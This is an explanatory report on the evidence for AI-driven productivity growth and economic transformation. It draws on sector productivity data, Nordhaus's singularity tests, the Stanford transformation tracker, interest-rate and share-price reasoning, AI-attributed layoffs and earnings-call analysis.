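Erik Brynjolfsson, the best-known advocate of a large AI effect, says that AI is creating "the potential to have massive productivity gains" (Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). If his J-curve applies to AI, weak results up to 2024 do not refute him. Wells contrasts him with the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that it was difficult to get very large gains for the whole economy from the tasks AI was then meant to do. AI can do much more now, so Acemoglu's argument has to be redone with new inputs, and Brynjolfsson's still has to be tested on new data.

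The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (October 2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. Across the whole economy, output per worker rose 2.2 percent, compared with an average of 1.2 percent. Unlike the CSIS industry figures, these cover a period when many firms were using AI.

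How much this could add to national growth depends on the sector's size. It employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that each of them produces about four times the national average, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. Its extra growth would therefore add

0.07 × (13.7 − 7.7) = 0.4 percentage points

to growth in national output per worker. That growth was about 1 point above its average, so the information sector could account for around two-fifths of the difference. The weight is approximate, because it comes from output adjusted for inflation. The right weight is the sector's share of value added at current prices, and if that were 5 percent, the addition would be 0.3 points.

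Either figure is large for such a small sector, but part of the extra growth may come from producing AI rather than using it. The sector includes data centres and software publishers as well as broadcasters and telephone companies. Suppose a cloud company with 100 staff opens a second data centre, hires five more people and doubles its output. Output per worker rises 90 percent, mostly because each worker now has far more equipment. The Kansas City Fed had already noticed productivity gains within the sector shifting from broadcasting and telecommunications towards publishing and data processing.

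A single fast year in a sector that usually grows quickly could also be chance. Separate TFP figures for data centres, publishers and broadcasters would help. The case that using AI raises productivity would be much stronger if TFP at newspapers and broadcasters, which mostly use AI rather than sell it, were also growing faster than its past trend. There is little sign of such an effect in factories, where output per hour fell 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

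### Did the rise begin after AI spread?

AI cannot have caused gains that came before firms used it. US output per hour was already above its pre-pandemic trend when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November 2026, Carollo and colleagues judge that most of the pickup came before generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects later. Most of their analysis dates from June, before the strong third quarter.

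AI could have added to an upturn that something else began. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the St. Louis Fed estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by about 1.1 percent in total. Spread over three years, that would be a little under 0.4 percentage points a year, or about a third of the rise in productivity growth from 1.3 to 2.4 percent.

Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, have produced a much larger estimate, and it shows how much can depend on timing. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, compared 61 private industries before and after 2021. They counted an industry as AI-intensive if it belonged to one of the quarter of sectors where the most companies used AI in 2022. Average TFP growth, in percent a year, was:

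| | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| Other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, about 2.1 points a year, and it is statistically significant. But two-fifths of it comes from the decline in the other industries, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

The effect is also too large to be plausible. In a sector that only just qualified as AI-intensive, about 7 percent of companies used AI. Even if those companies produced a quarter of the sector's output, their TFP would have had to grow more than 8 percentage points a year faster to account for the result. ChatGPT also did not exist for most of 2022, the first of the two years in the "after" period.

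Highfill and Samuels then repeated the analysis using companies' AI use in 2018. The estimate fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The two lists of AI-intensive sectors are the same except that the 2018 list includes finance and the 2022 list includes education. Because the result depends on which of those two sectors counts as AI-intensive, it is weak evidence for either view, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

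A later BEA paper, *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, makes finer comparisons, between the same industry in different states. It found that output had grown more strongly since 2020 where more workers reported frequent AI use in 2025–26. It did not find this with employers' reports of AI use, which vary only by industry. The output data end in 2024, so the stronger growth came before the measured AI use. Growing businesses may have adopted AI sooner, and the paper does not claim to have found a cause.

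### What revisions and later releases could change

The official figures keep changing. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for the year to the third quarter at 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). A month later it raised that figure to 2.4 percent and its annualised estimate for the quarter from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, almost entirely because newer data showed higher output. Mutikani links the change to a revision in GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent.

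The 1.3-point revision to that quarter is larger than the acceleration since 2022 that economists are trying to explain. It raised the year-on-year estimate by only 0.3 points, because one quarter's annualised growth counts for a quarter of the annual figure.

Figures for hours can change too. Suppose the bureau later finds that total hours in the third quarter of 2026 were 0.5 percent lower than it first estimated, and leaves the year-earlier figure unchanged. Hours would then have fallen 0.3 percent over the year instead of rising 0.2 percent, and productivity growth would be 2.9 percent. Some revisions come years later. The December release included new benchmarks for manufacturing output in 2022 and 2023.

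Growth figures can also change because statistical agencies change what they count. Highfill and Samuels note that about 13 years passed between Solow's remark about computers and a consensus that information technology had contributed greatly to growth. During that time, the BEA began to treat software as an investment, which changed the growth figures. For AI, they recommend surveys with finer industry detail and the same questions every year, and clear definitions that separate producing AI from using it. They also want fewer "don't know" answers. In 2022, a quarter of companies gave that answer when asked whether they used AI.

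Governments have to make budgets before they know whether AI explains the rise in productivity. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, added an AI adjustment to its productivity forecast in February 2026. It estimates that each 0.1-percentage-point change in productivity growth alters the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. CSIS calculates that federal borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast if the part of the upturn that comes from slower growth in hours worked were to reverse completely.

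The competing explanations make different predictions about what later releases will show:

| Explanation | Productivity growth | Where the gains are |
|---|---|---|
| Firms shed surplus staff | Slips back towards 1.3 percent as hiring recovers | Industries that hoarded workers |
| Firms work staff and equipment harder | Falls when demand weakens | Industries with full order books |
| The mix of workers changes | Slows once the mix settles | Industries that relied on immigrants or temporary staff |
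| AI makes work more efficient | Stays high even if hiring recovers | Industries that use AI most, with a widening lead |

The next productivity release, on 4 February 2027, will give a first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026. It can add to the evidence on output and hours but will not settle the question, partly because it will not include the industry detail that Luck needed. Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 will matter more, because economists can use them to repeat his test for years when far more firms used AI. If productivity growth stays above 2 percent while hours start growing again, labour hoarding will become a poor explanation. If productivity in the industries that use AI most has also risen further above each industry's earlier trend, AI will be the most likely cause.

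## Testing the whole economy for a break in growth

Besides speeding up productivity growth, a transformation should increase the share of income that goes to owners of capital, make computers and software a larger part of what companies own, and raise long-term interest rates. Economists have built tests for each of these effects.

### When cheap computing speeds up everything else

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked when fast progress in computing would make the whole economy grow faster and faster. He called that outcome a singularity and set its threshold at growth of 20 percent a year. Cheap computing is not enough to cause one, because people also need food and houses, which take labour, energy and materials to produce.

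In his model the outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines as machines get cheaper. Suppose machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers. If firms then use 12.5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 1.25. Their spending on machines rises about 1 percent relative to spending on workers (0.9 × 1.125 = 1.0125), so capital's share of income rises. If they use only 8 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.8, and capital's share falls.

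These small shifts add up. If the elasticity σ stays constant,

capital share ÷ labour share is proportional to (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where *effective* capital counts a machine that does twice as much as two machines. Suppose capital's share starts at 40 percent and effective capital per worker grows a thousandfold:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share afterwards |
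|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.25 | 73% |

The share matters because it determines how much the growth of capital adds to the growth of output:

output growth = capital share × growth of effective capital + labour share × growth of labour.

With a constant workforce and effective capital growing 15 percent a year, output grows 6 percent a year when capital's share is 40 percent, and 12 percent when it is 80 percent. People invest part of the extra output in more machines, so growth keeps accelerating if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth.

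Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves 10 percent a year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages soar too, because total output grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks. Pay can therefore rise even as capital's share rises.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus then checked whether the US economy was behaving like the simulation, using data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

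| Test | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
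| Information capital, such as computers and software, is a rising share of all capital | Rising, although the share of computers and similar equipment had slipped | Positive |
| Official figures hide fast productivity growth | No broad sign of it | Negative |

For the last test, he looked at industries outside information technology. Uncounted improvements in computers would show up there as fast productivity growth, but productivity did not grow fast in most of these industries.

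Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the two positive results implied a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. If the US share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

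Nordhaus also tested whether consumers could speed up growth by spending a growing share of their money on whatever gets cheaper fastest. Across 89 categories of US consumption going back to 1929, they tended to do the reverse. As manufactured goods get cheaper, for example, a household may spend a larger share of its budget on things like medical care. He estimated that this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

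### Could the model miss a sudden change?

A slow trend is a poor guide to the future if its cause can change suddenly. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution come from decades when machines could do little mental work. Nordhaus says there is no reason the elasticity should stay constant, and that it seems to have risen.

A higher elasticity would bring the date much closer. At an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker must grow nearly 7,800-fold to raise capital's share from 40 to 80 percent, which takes 64 years at 15 percent a year. At an elasticity of 2, it must grow only 36-fold, which takes 26 years. Extrapolating the old trend would not predict this rise until the share began to climb faster.

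Nordhaus uses pilots to show how abruptly productivity could change within a single job. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none.

Others have criticised the choice of model. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* thought that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and made strong assumptions about what technological change would look like, but still counted the results as evidence against a singularity soon. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that other models of a singularity are possible and asked whether anyone could write down a simple one that fits the data better. That seems a fair challenge to people who expect a break. If they reject these six tests, they should say which statistics would change first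 under their own model.

### How the Stanford tracker works

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker updates this approach every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to obtain. It also left out hidden productivity growth, although it plans to add a measure based on what people would accept to give up a product. (Its surveys of that kind found that users valued generative AI slightly less in July 2026 than in March, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.)

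The Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats each of its 12 series in the same way:

1. It arranges the series so that a rise points towards transformation. Shares cannot exceed 100 percent, so it converts them to log odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), which have no upper limit.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last.
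3. It uses the fitted trend to simulate many alternative histories and fits a new trend to each. This allows for the chance that the original estimate was off.
4. It simulates what would have happened after 2019 if the series had stayed around its 2010 trend level.
5. It compares the average of the latest year of real data with the simulations.

Suppose the lab runs 1,000 simulations for electricity, and actual growth over the past year is higher than in 870 of them. That puts the reading at the 87th percentile, which counts as mild evidence. Mild evidence starts at the 80th percentile and strong evidence at the 95th. Readings between the 20th and the 80th are neutral.

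These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Reading | The lab's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
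| Supply-chain capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Supply-chain capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic and rising |
| Software and research as a share of fixed assets | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
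| Primary energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

That makes six neutral indicators, four mild and two strong. In May, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had counted seven neutral, three mild and two strong, so one indicator had moved from neutral to mild. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation on either date, and its summary page still carried that conclusion in November.

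All three measures of growth are neutral. The six indicators that do show a signal cover who receives income, what companies own, the cost of borrowing and the supply of electricity. An investment boom could produce signals in much the same indicators.

### The capital share, along the whole supply chain

The capital share is the indicator most directly tied to Nordhaus's model, but it is hard to interpret. His figures count all income other than employees' pay as capital income, including allowances for worn-out equipment, the earnings of the self-employed and, in the whole-economy version, income from housing. Some economists attribute a substantial part of the share's rise since the 1990s to housing or mismeasurement.

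The speed of a rise in capital's share would be more telling than the rise itself. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share would rise by between 3 and 4 percentage points a year until 2030, which would be easy to distinguish from the old trend of half a point a year.

The tracker's two supply-chain indicators help to show where machines are replacing people. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up with owners of capital after every supplier has paid its own workers and suppliers. For each product,

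supply-chain capital share = own capital income per dollar of sales + the sum, over all inputs, of (spending on the input per dollar of sales × the input's own supply-chain capital share).

Suppose a company sells a server for $100. It pays its workers $30, keeps $20 for its owners and spends $50 on chips. The chipmaker pays $10 in wages, keeps $25 and spends $15 on materials. The materials company pays $9 in wages and keeps $6. Owners of capital receive $20 + $25 + $6 = $51 of the $100, so the supply-chain capital share is 51 percent, even though the server company pays more to its workers than to its owners.

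At 100 percent, nobody in the chain would receive a wage for making the server, and machines would in effect be reproducing themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which uses government tables of what industries buy from one another, explains that once machines do all the work, growth is limited by how fast physical capital can make more of itself.

Electronics is an obvious place to look for AI's effect on capital's share, since it produces the hardware that AI runs on. Capital's share in electronics has been flat or falling slightly, while its share of the whole economy has kept rising. This is a good reason to doubt that AI explains much of the national trend.

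### How much two strong readings prove

If the 12 series were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, two or more would give a strong reading about 12 percent of the time, so two strong readings are weak evidence by themselves. The full set looks more unusual, because six or more readings at or above the 80th percentile would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

But the series are not independent. Software appears in two of the six, and an upswing in investment can raise several at once. If the 12 series moved in six identical pairs, the chance of two or more false strong readings would rise from 12 to 26 percent.

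The choice of baseline has an even larger effect. Suppose capital's share was 36 percent in 2010, had been rising by 0.3 points a year, and usually stayed within about 1.5 points (one standard deviation) of its trend. If that trend continued, the share would be 40.8 percent in 2026. A test against the 2010 level would treat this as strong evidence of a break, because it is more than three standard deviations higher, even though the share had only followed its old trend.

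In Nordhaus's model, a singularity begins with a steady rise in the capital share, which gives some support to the lab's choice of baseline. But testing whether growth has broken from its past requires the other comparison too, so the lab could publish both sets of readings. It could also run the same rules on the internet boom of the late 1990s, with older data as the baseline, to see how many alarms an ordinary technology sets off. There would probably be at least one alarm, because information equipment's share of all equipment was as high in the early 2000s as it is now.

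The tracker should be much better at detecting a large acceleration than a small one. Suppose output growth averages 2.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from year to year. Growth would then count as mild evidence from about 3.8 percent and as strong evidence from about 5 percent. A year of 5.4 percent growth, the rate in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, would be strong evidence, while a rise to 3 percent would fall below the threshold for even mild evidence.

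### Energy

An economy that builds machines at an explosive rate should use far more energy. Electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual, but primary energy consumption, which includes the fuel that lorries and factories burn, is not growing faster than usual.

Electricity use is a poor way to tell the hypotheses apart. If data centres use 5 percent of a country's electricity and their use grows 20 percent a year, they add one percentage point to the growth in total electricity use, whether or not anyone benefits from what the servers do. Primary energy use is probably a better test of a transformation in the physical economy, because mines, factories and transport would all have to expand. But gains in efficiency could hide part of the change. Nordhaus calculates that a desktop computer of the 2010s needed roughly ten trillion times less power per calculation than ENIAC,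 one of the first electronic computers.

### What interest rates should do

Output statistics describe the past, but long-term interest rates depend partly on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer have little reason to save and some reason to borrow.

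In the simplest version,

*r* = ρ + γ*g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures how much people prefer to have things sooner, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1. Growth of 1 percent then gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31.

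A risk of extinction raises ρ, because people who may not live to spend their savings save less. A 1 percent chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. High rates would therefore suggest that investors expected something dramatic, but wouldn't show whether they expected it to be good or bad.

Investors are more likely to give transformation some probability than to be sure of it. Suppose growth is 1 percent a year, with some chance that it jumps to 30 percent after five years and stays there. With the same ρ and γ, the real rate on a ten-year bond would be:

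| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 15.7% |

If most investors were nearly certain that transformative AI was coming, the effect on long-run interest rates would be unmistakable. If they gave it a one in ten chance, rates would rise by less than a percentage point, and many other things can cause a rise of that size. Federal Reserve officials disagree about where long-run rates are heading (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). One expected AI to raise them, while another argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing them down strongly.

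Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates on government bonds from many countries. Where they could, they used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are already real rates. For other bonds, they subtracted professional forecasts of inflation from a survey covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

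The direction of the effect was consistent, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates. The estimates also imply a γ nearer 0.5 than 1, so a jump in growth from 1 to 30 percent would add about 15 points to the real rate, instead of the 29 points implied by a γ of 1. A rise of 15 points would still be obvious, but the weak fit makes small movements harder to interpret.

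In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates since then have given the optimists little support. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, discussed, among other topics, why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not yet showing up in interest rates.

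A moderate rise in real interest rates would not prove much either. Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, points out that real rates also rose during the 1990s productivity boom, from a higher level than today's.

### How bonds react to new AI models

The level of interest rates reflects everything that affects saving and borrowing. To isolate AI's effect, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at what happened to US government bonds when new models came out. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

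Rates fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple theory, they should have risen if each release made investors expect faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with movements at randomly chosen dates and around other events, such as Federal Reserve meetings. They also checked that no three releases accounted for the pattern. An earlier version of the study had found the pattern in 17 releases, and it persisted when new data were added. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around the release of models whose weights companies keep private, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can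 download.

The evidence is still hard to assess. The six weeks after each of 30 releases add up to 180 weeks, more than the roughly 160 weeks in the study, so the periods overlap heavily and the researchers had to separate them statistically. If each release had permanently lowered rates by a tenth of a point, all 30 would have lowered them by three points. But the Stanford tracker shows elevated real rates, so either the effect fades or something else has more than offset it.

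Taken literally, the standard model implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or complete abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to do either, and Andrews and Farboodi take other explanations seriously.

### Why rates might stay low anyway

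One explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth brings in more tax, so investors may worry less about whether the United States can manage its debts. Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that this could account for the falls in yields. If news of a better model raised a bond's yield by 0.1 percentage points because of growth and lowered it by 0.2 because of safer debt, the yield would fall by 0.1 even though investors had become more optimistic.

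Another possibility is that most people do not expect to share in the growth. An office worker who thinks AI will make shareholders rich and eliminate her job has good reason to save more and to keep her savings in safe assets. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model of this by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In his baseline case, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

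Uneven gains can also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model in which households compete to own wealth before AI arrives. In that model, expectations alone could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Because the same economist's two models give opposite predictions, an analyst has to decide who will gain from AI before using interest rates as a test.

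Risk can also hold rates down, since people save more when the future is uncertain. Wachter and Wachter estimated that technology companies' spending on AI implies long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, with a great deal of risk. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point in their estimates.

The simple formula also assumes that extra money loses value as people get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI brought new things that people badly wanted to buy, such as a treatment that added decades of healthy life, extra money would stay valuable to the rich, and they would keep saving to buy those things.

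Investors may also not be paying attention. Someone convinced that growth will explode can bet on higher interest rates, but might lose money for ten years before being proved right, so few people have a strong reason to correct a mistake about the distant future. The bond study is some evidence against complete inattention, because investors seem to react to new AI models.

Together these objections make low rates a much weaker argument against transformative AI than they seemed in 2023. But low rates are still hard to reconcile with most investors believing that everyone will soon be far richer.

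### What share prices can show

Share prices attract more attention than bond yields but are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues give four reasons:

- If AI caused human extinction, shares would be worthless, so the price mixes hopes of growth with fears of disaster.
- AI companies might not keep the profits. They could promise to give them away, or a government could take them.
- The company that succeeds might not be one whose shares the public can buy.
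- Faster growth raises interest rates as well as profits, and higher rates make future profits worth less today.

A standard formula for the value of a share shows how the last of these works:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (discount rate − growth of dividends).

Suppose a share will pay $5, dividends grow 2 percent a year and investors discount them at 7 percent. The share is worth $100. Then everyone learns that growth will be 5 percent instead. If γ is 0.5, the discount rate rises by 1.5 points and the price rises to $143. If γ is 1, the price does not change. If γ is 2, it falls to $62.50. Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1, so they also disagree about whether good news about growth should raise or lower the average share price.

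Shares in AI companies fell heavily in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters attributed the drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

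A fall of that size could mean that investors think a transformation is less likely, or that they expect AI companies to gain less from one. Suppose an AI company's share would be worth $240 if a transformation happened and $40 otherwise, and investors put the chance at 30 percent. The share would trade at $100. It would fall to $88 if investors lowered the chance to 24 percent, or if they kept it at 30 percent but expected competition to cut the share's value in a transformation to $200.

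The autumn decline is modest evidence for the investment boom hypothesis, which predicts that lenders and shareholders will lose patience. It barely helps us choose between the other two hypotheses.

A crash in share prices could come too late to stop a transformation. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which temporary optimism raises share prices, and high prices encourage companies to invest. If the optimism ends early, the economy returns to where it started. If it lasts until companies have installed enough capital, the correction lowers share prices but leaves the capital in place, and the economy continues towards a state with more capital, higher wages and lower real interest rates. This is one more reason not to treat low rates as proof that no transformation has happened.

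Comparing different kinds of company would be more useful than watching the whole index. If chipmakers and cloud companies lost value while the insurers, law firms and hospital groups that use AI most outperformed similar companies, investors would probably expect AI to get cheaper and its benefits to go to its users. If the heavy users also fell behind, that would suggest investors doubted the technology itself.

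## Checking dramatic claims about AI's effects

Most people never read a productivity release or a payroll study. They learn about AI's effects from headlines, company announcements and viral essays, where the claims that spread furthest tend to be that AI has changed everything or that it has changed nothing. Six questions help to check a claim of either kind:

1. *What did someone measure?* An announced job cut is a plan, and the share of code that AI writes is not a measure of productivity.
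2. *Out of what total?* "Ninety-five percent" could refer to companies, projects or dollars.
3. *Compared with what?* The relevant comparison is what would have happened without AI.
4. *Who gains if people believe it?*
5. *Did the speaker pay a cost to act on it?*
6. *Does an independent source show the same?* Ten articles about one survey are still one source.

The first three questions alone can greatly reduce a claimed effect. Suppose an insurer announces that AI has made its claims work 80 percent faster. The figure is accurate but covers only letter-writing, which used to take 10 minutes of a 100-minute job and now takes 2. That saves 8 percent of the time on each claim where the tool is used. The insurer uses it on half of its claims, so the average saving is 4 percent. New templates would have cut letter-writing to 7 minutes anyway, so AI accounts for only 5 of the 8 minutes saved,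 which lowers its average saving to 2.5 percent.

A statement can be uninformative when the speaker has an interest in making it, though that interest does not make the claim false. If the insurer would have made the same announcement whether or not the tool worked, the announcement's likelihood ratio is 1. A promise to pay customers $100 whenever a claim takes more than two days would be better evidence, because the insurer would lose money if the tool failed.

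### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It adds up the cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. It does not independently check what caused each cut (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

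AI's share of announced job cuts rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent, even faster than the number of AI cuts, partly because the total fell. The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that employers announced 692,510 cuts of all kinds, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier, and that government cuts fell by 92 percent. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12 percent of it. The AI cuts amount to less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States.

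The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed 28 percent of November's job cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That is about 21,000 jobs, compared with about 9,000 in the previous three months combined. One company may explain most of the jump. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of these cuts are Procter & Gamble's, much of November's figure comes from a plan that will take about four years to carry out.

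AI can also be a convenient explanation for layoffs, since investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people or lost customers. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, recounts a conversation between the economist Ilian Mihov and an executive whose company had publicly blamed AI for layoffs. In private, the executive said the company was "right-sizing" after hiring too many people around the time of the pandemic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice Fortune (2026) calls "AI washing", but that AI is displacing some workers too.

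Relatively few such companies could distort the count. Suppose AI caused 5 percent of the cuts, and the employers who made those cuts all said so. If employers also wrongly blamed AI for one in six of the remaining cuts, AI's reported share would be 21 percent.

Some job cuts are only partly misattributed to AI, because AI prompted them but not by being able to do the workers' jobs. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 60 percent of whom had reduced headcount because they *expected* AI to make their companies more efficient. Only 2 percent had made large reductions because of AI they were already using. Other companies cut staff to free up cash for AI investments, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

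Employers have blamed AI for job cuts in public announcements but not in layoff notices to New York State. Since March 2025, the state's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a box for "technological innovation or automation". National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year and none ticked the box. Nationally, employers blamed AI for about 5 percent of announced cuts in 2025. If the same proportion of the New York companies had cut jobs because of AI, and all had answered honestly, the chance that none of 160 would tick the box would have been about one in 2,000. So employers probably exaggerate AI's role in announcements, hide it from the state, or both.

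The New York form also has weaknesses. It does not define automation, and employers may not know whether they have to answer or whether AI must be the only cause. They may also want to avoid attention from officials. California will be a second test, because a law signed in September 2026 requires employers to disclose more when AI causes a mass layoff (Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026)).

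Independent data show no wave of AI layoffs. SIEPR finds that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. But layoff counts could miss some of AI's effects, since companies can also shrink by hiring less, as studies of young workers suggest. In the survey of executives, 29 percent said they were hiring fewer people than usual.

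### What executives say on earnings calls

Listed companies hold a call with investors every quarter to discuss their results. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), published on 31 July, analyses about 490,000 transcripts of these calls from 2000 to 2025. The transcripts cover 5,198 US firms, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026). The researchers searched for sentences containing words related to productivity, such as "efficiency", and used a language model to identify which of them were about AI. The share about AI rose from 1.5 percent in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Monsanto's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

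The study counts sentences about productivity, so it does not show that AI accounts for 15 percent of productivity gains. Of every 1,000 such sentences in late 2025, 156 were about AI. About 95 percent of those concerned gains that executives expect in the future, and only about 8 described something else. Of the 844 sentences that were not about AI, about 74 percent looked ahead and roughly 220 did not.

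Executives described productivity as rising in 95 percent of the sentences about AI and 75 percent of the others, so they are hopeful about productivity in general and more so about AI. The 20-point difference is a better guide to their optimism about AI than the 95 percent alone.

The share of sentences about AI that refer to the future has held steady since 2023, although some of the gains that executives predicted that year should have arrived by 2025. For example, a company that said in 2023 that AI would soon speed up its billing should by now be able to say that it has. The steady share is modest evidence that the gains are slow to arrive. Companies that started using AI later would still be talking about the future, which could keep the share high even if early users had begun to report results.

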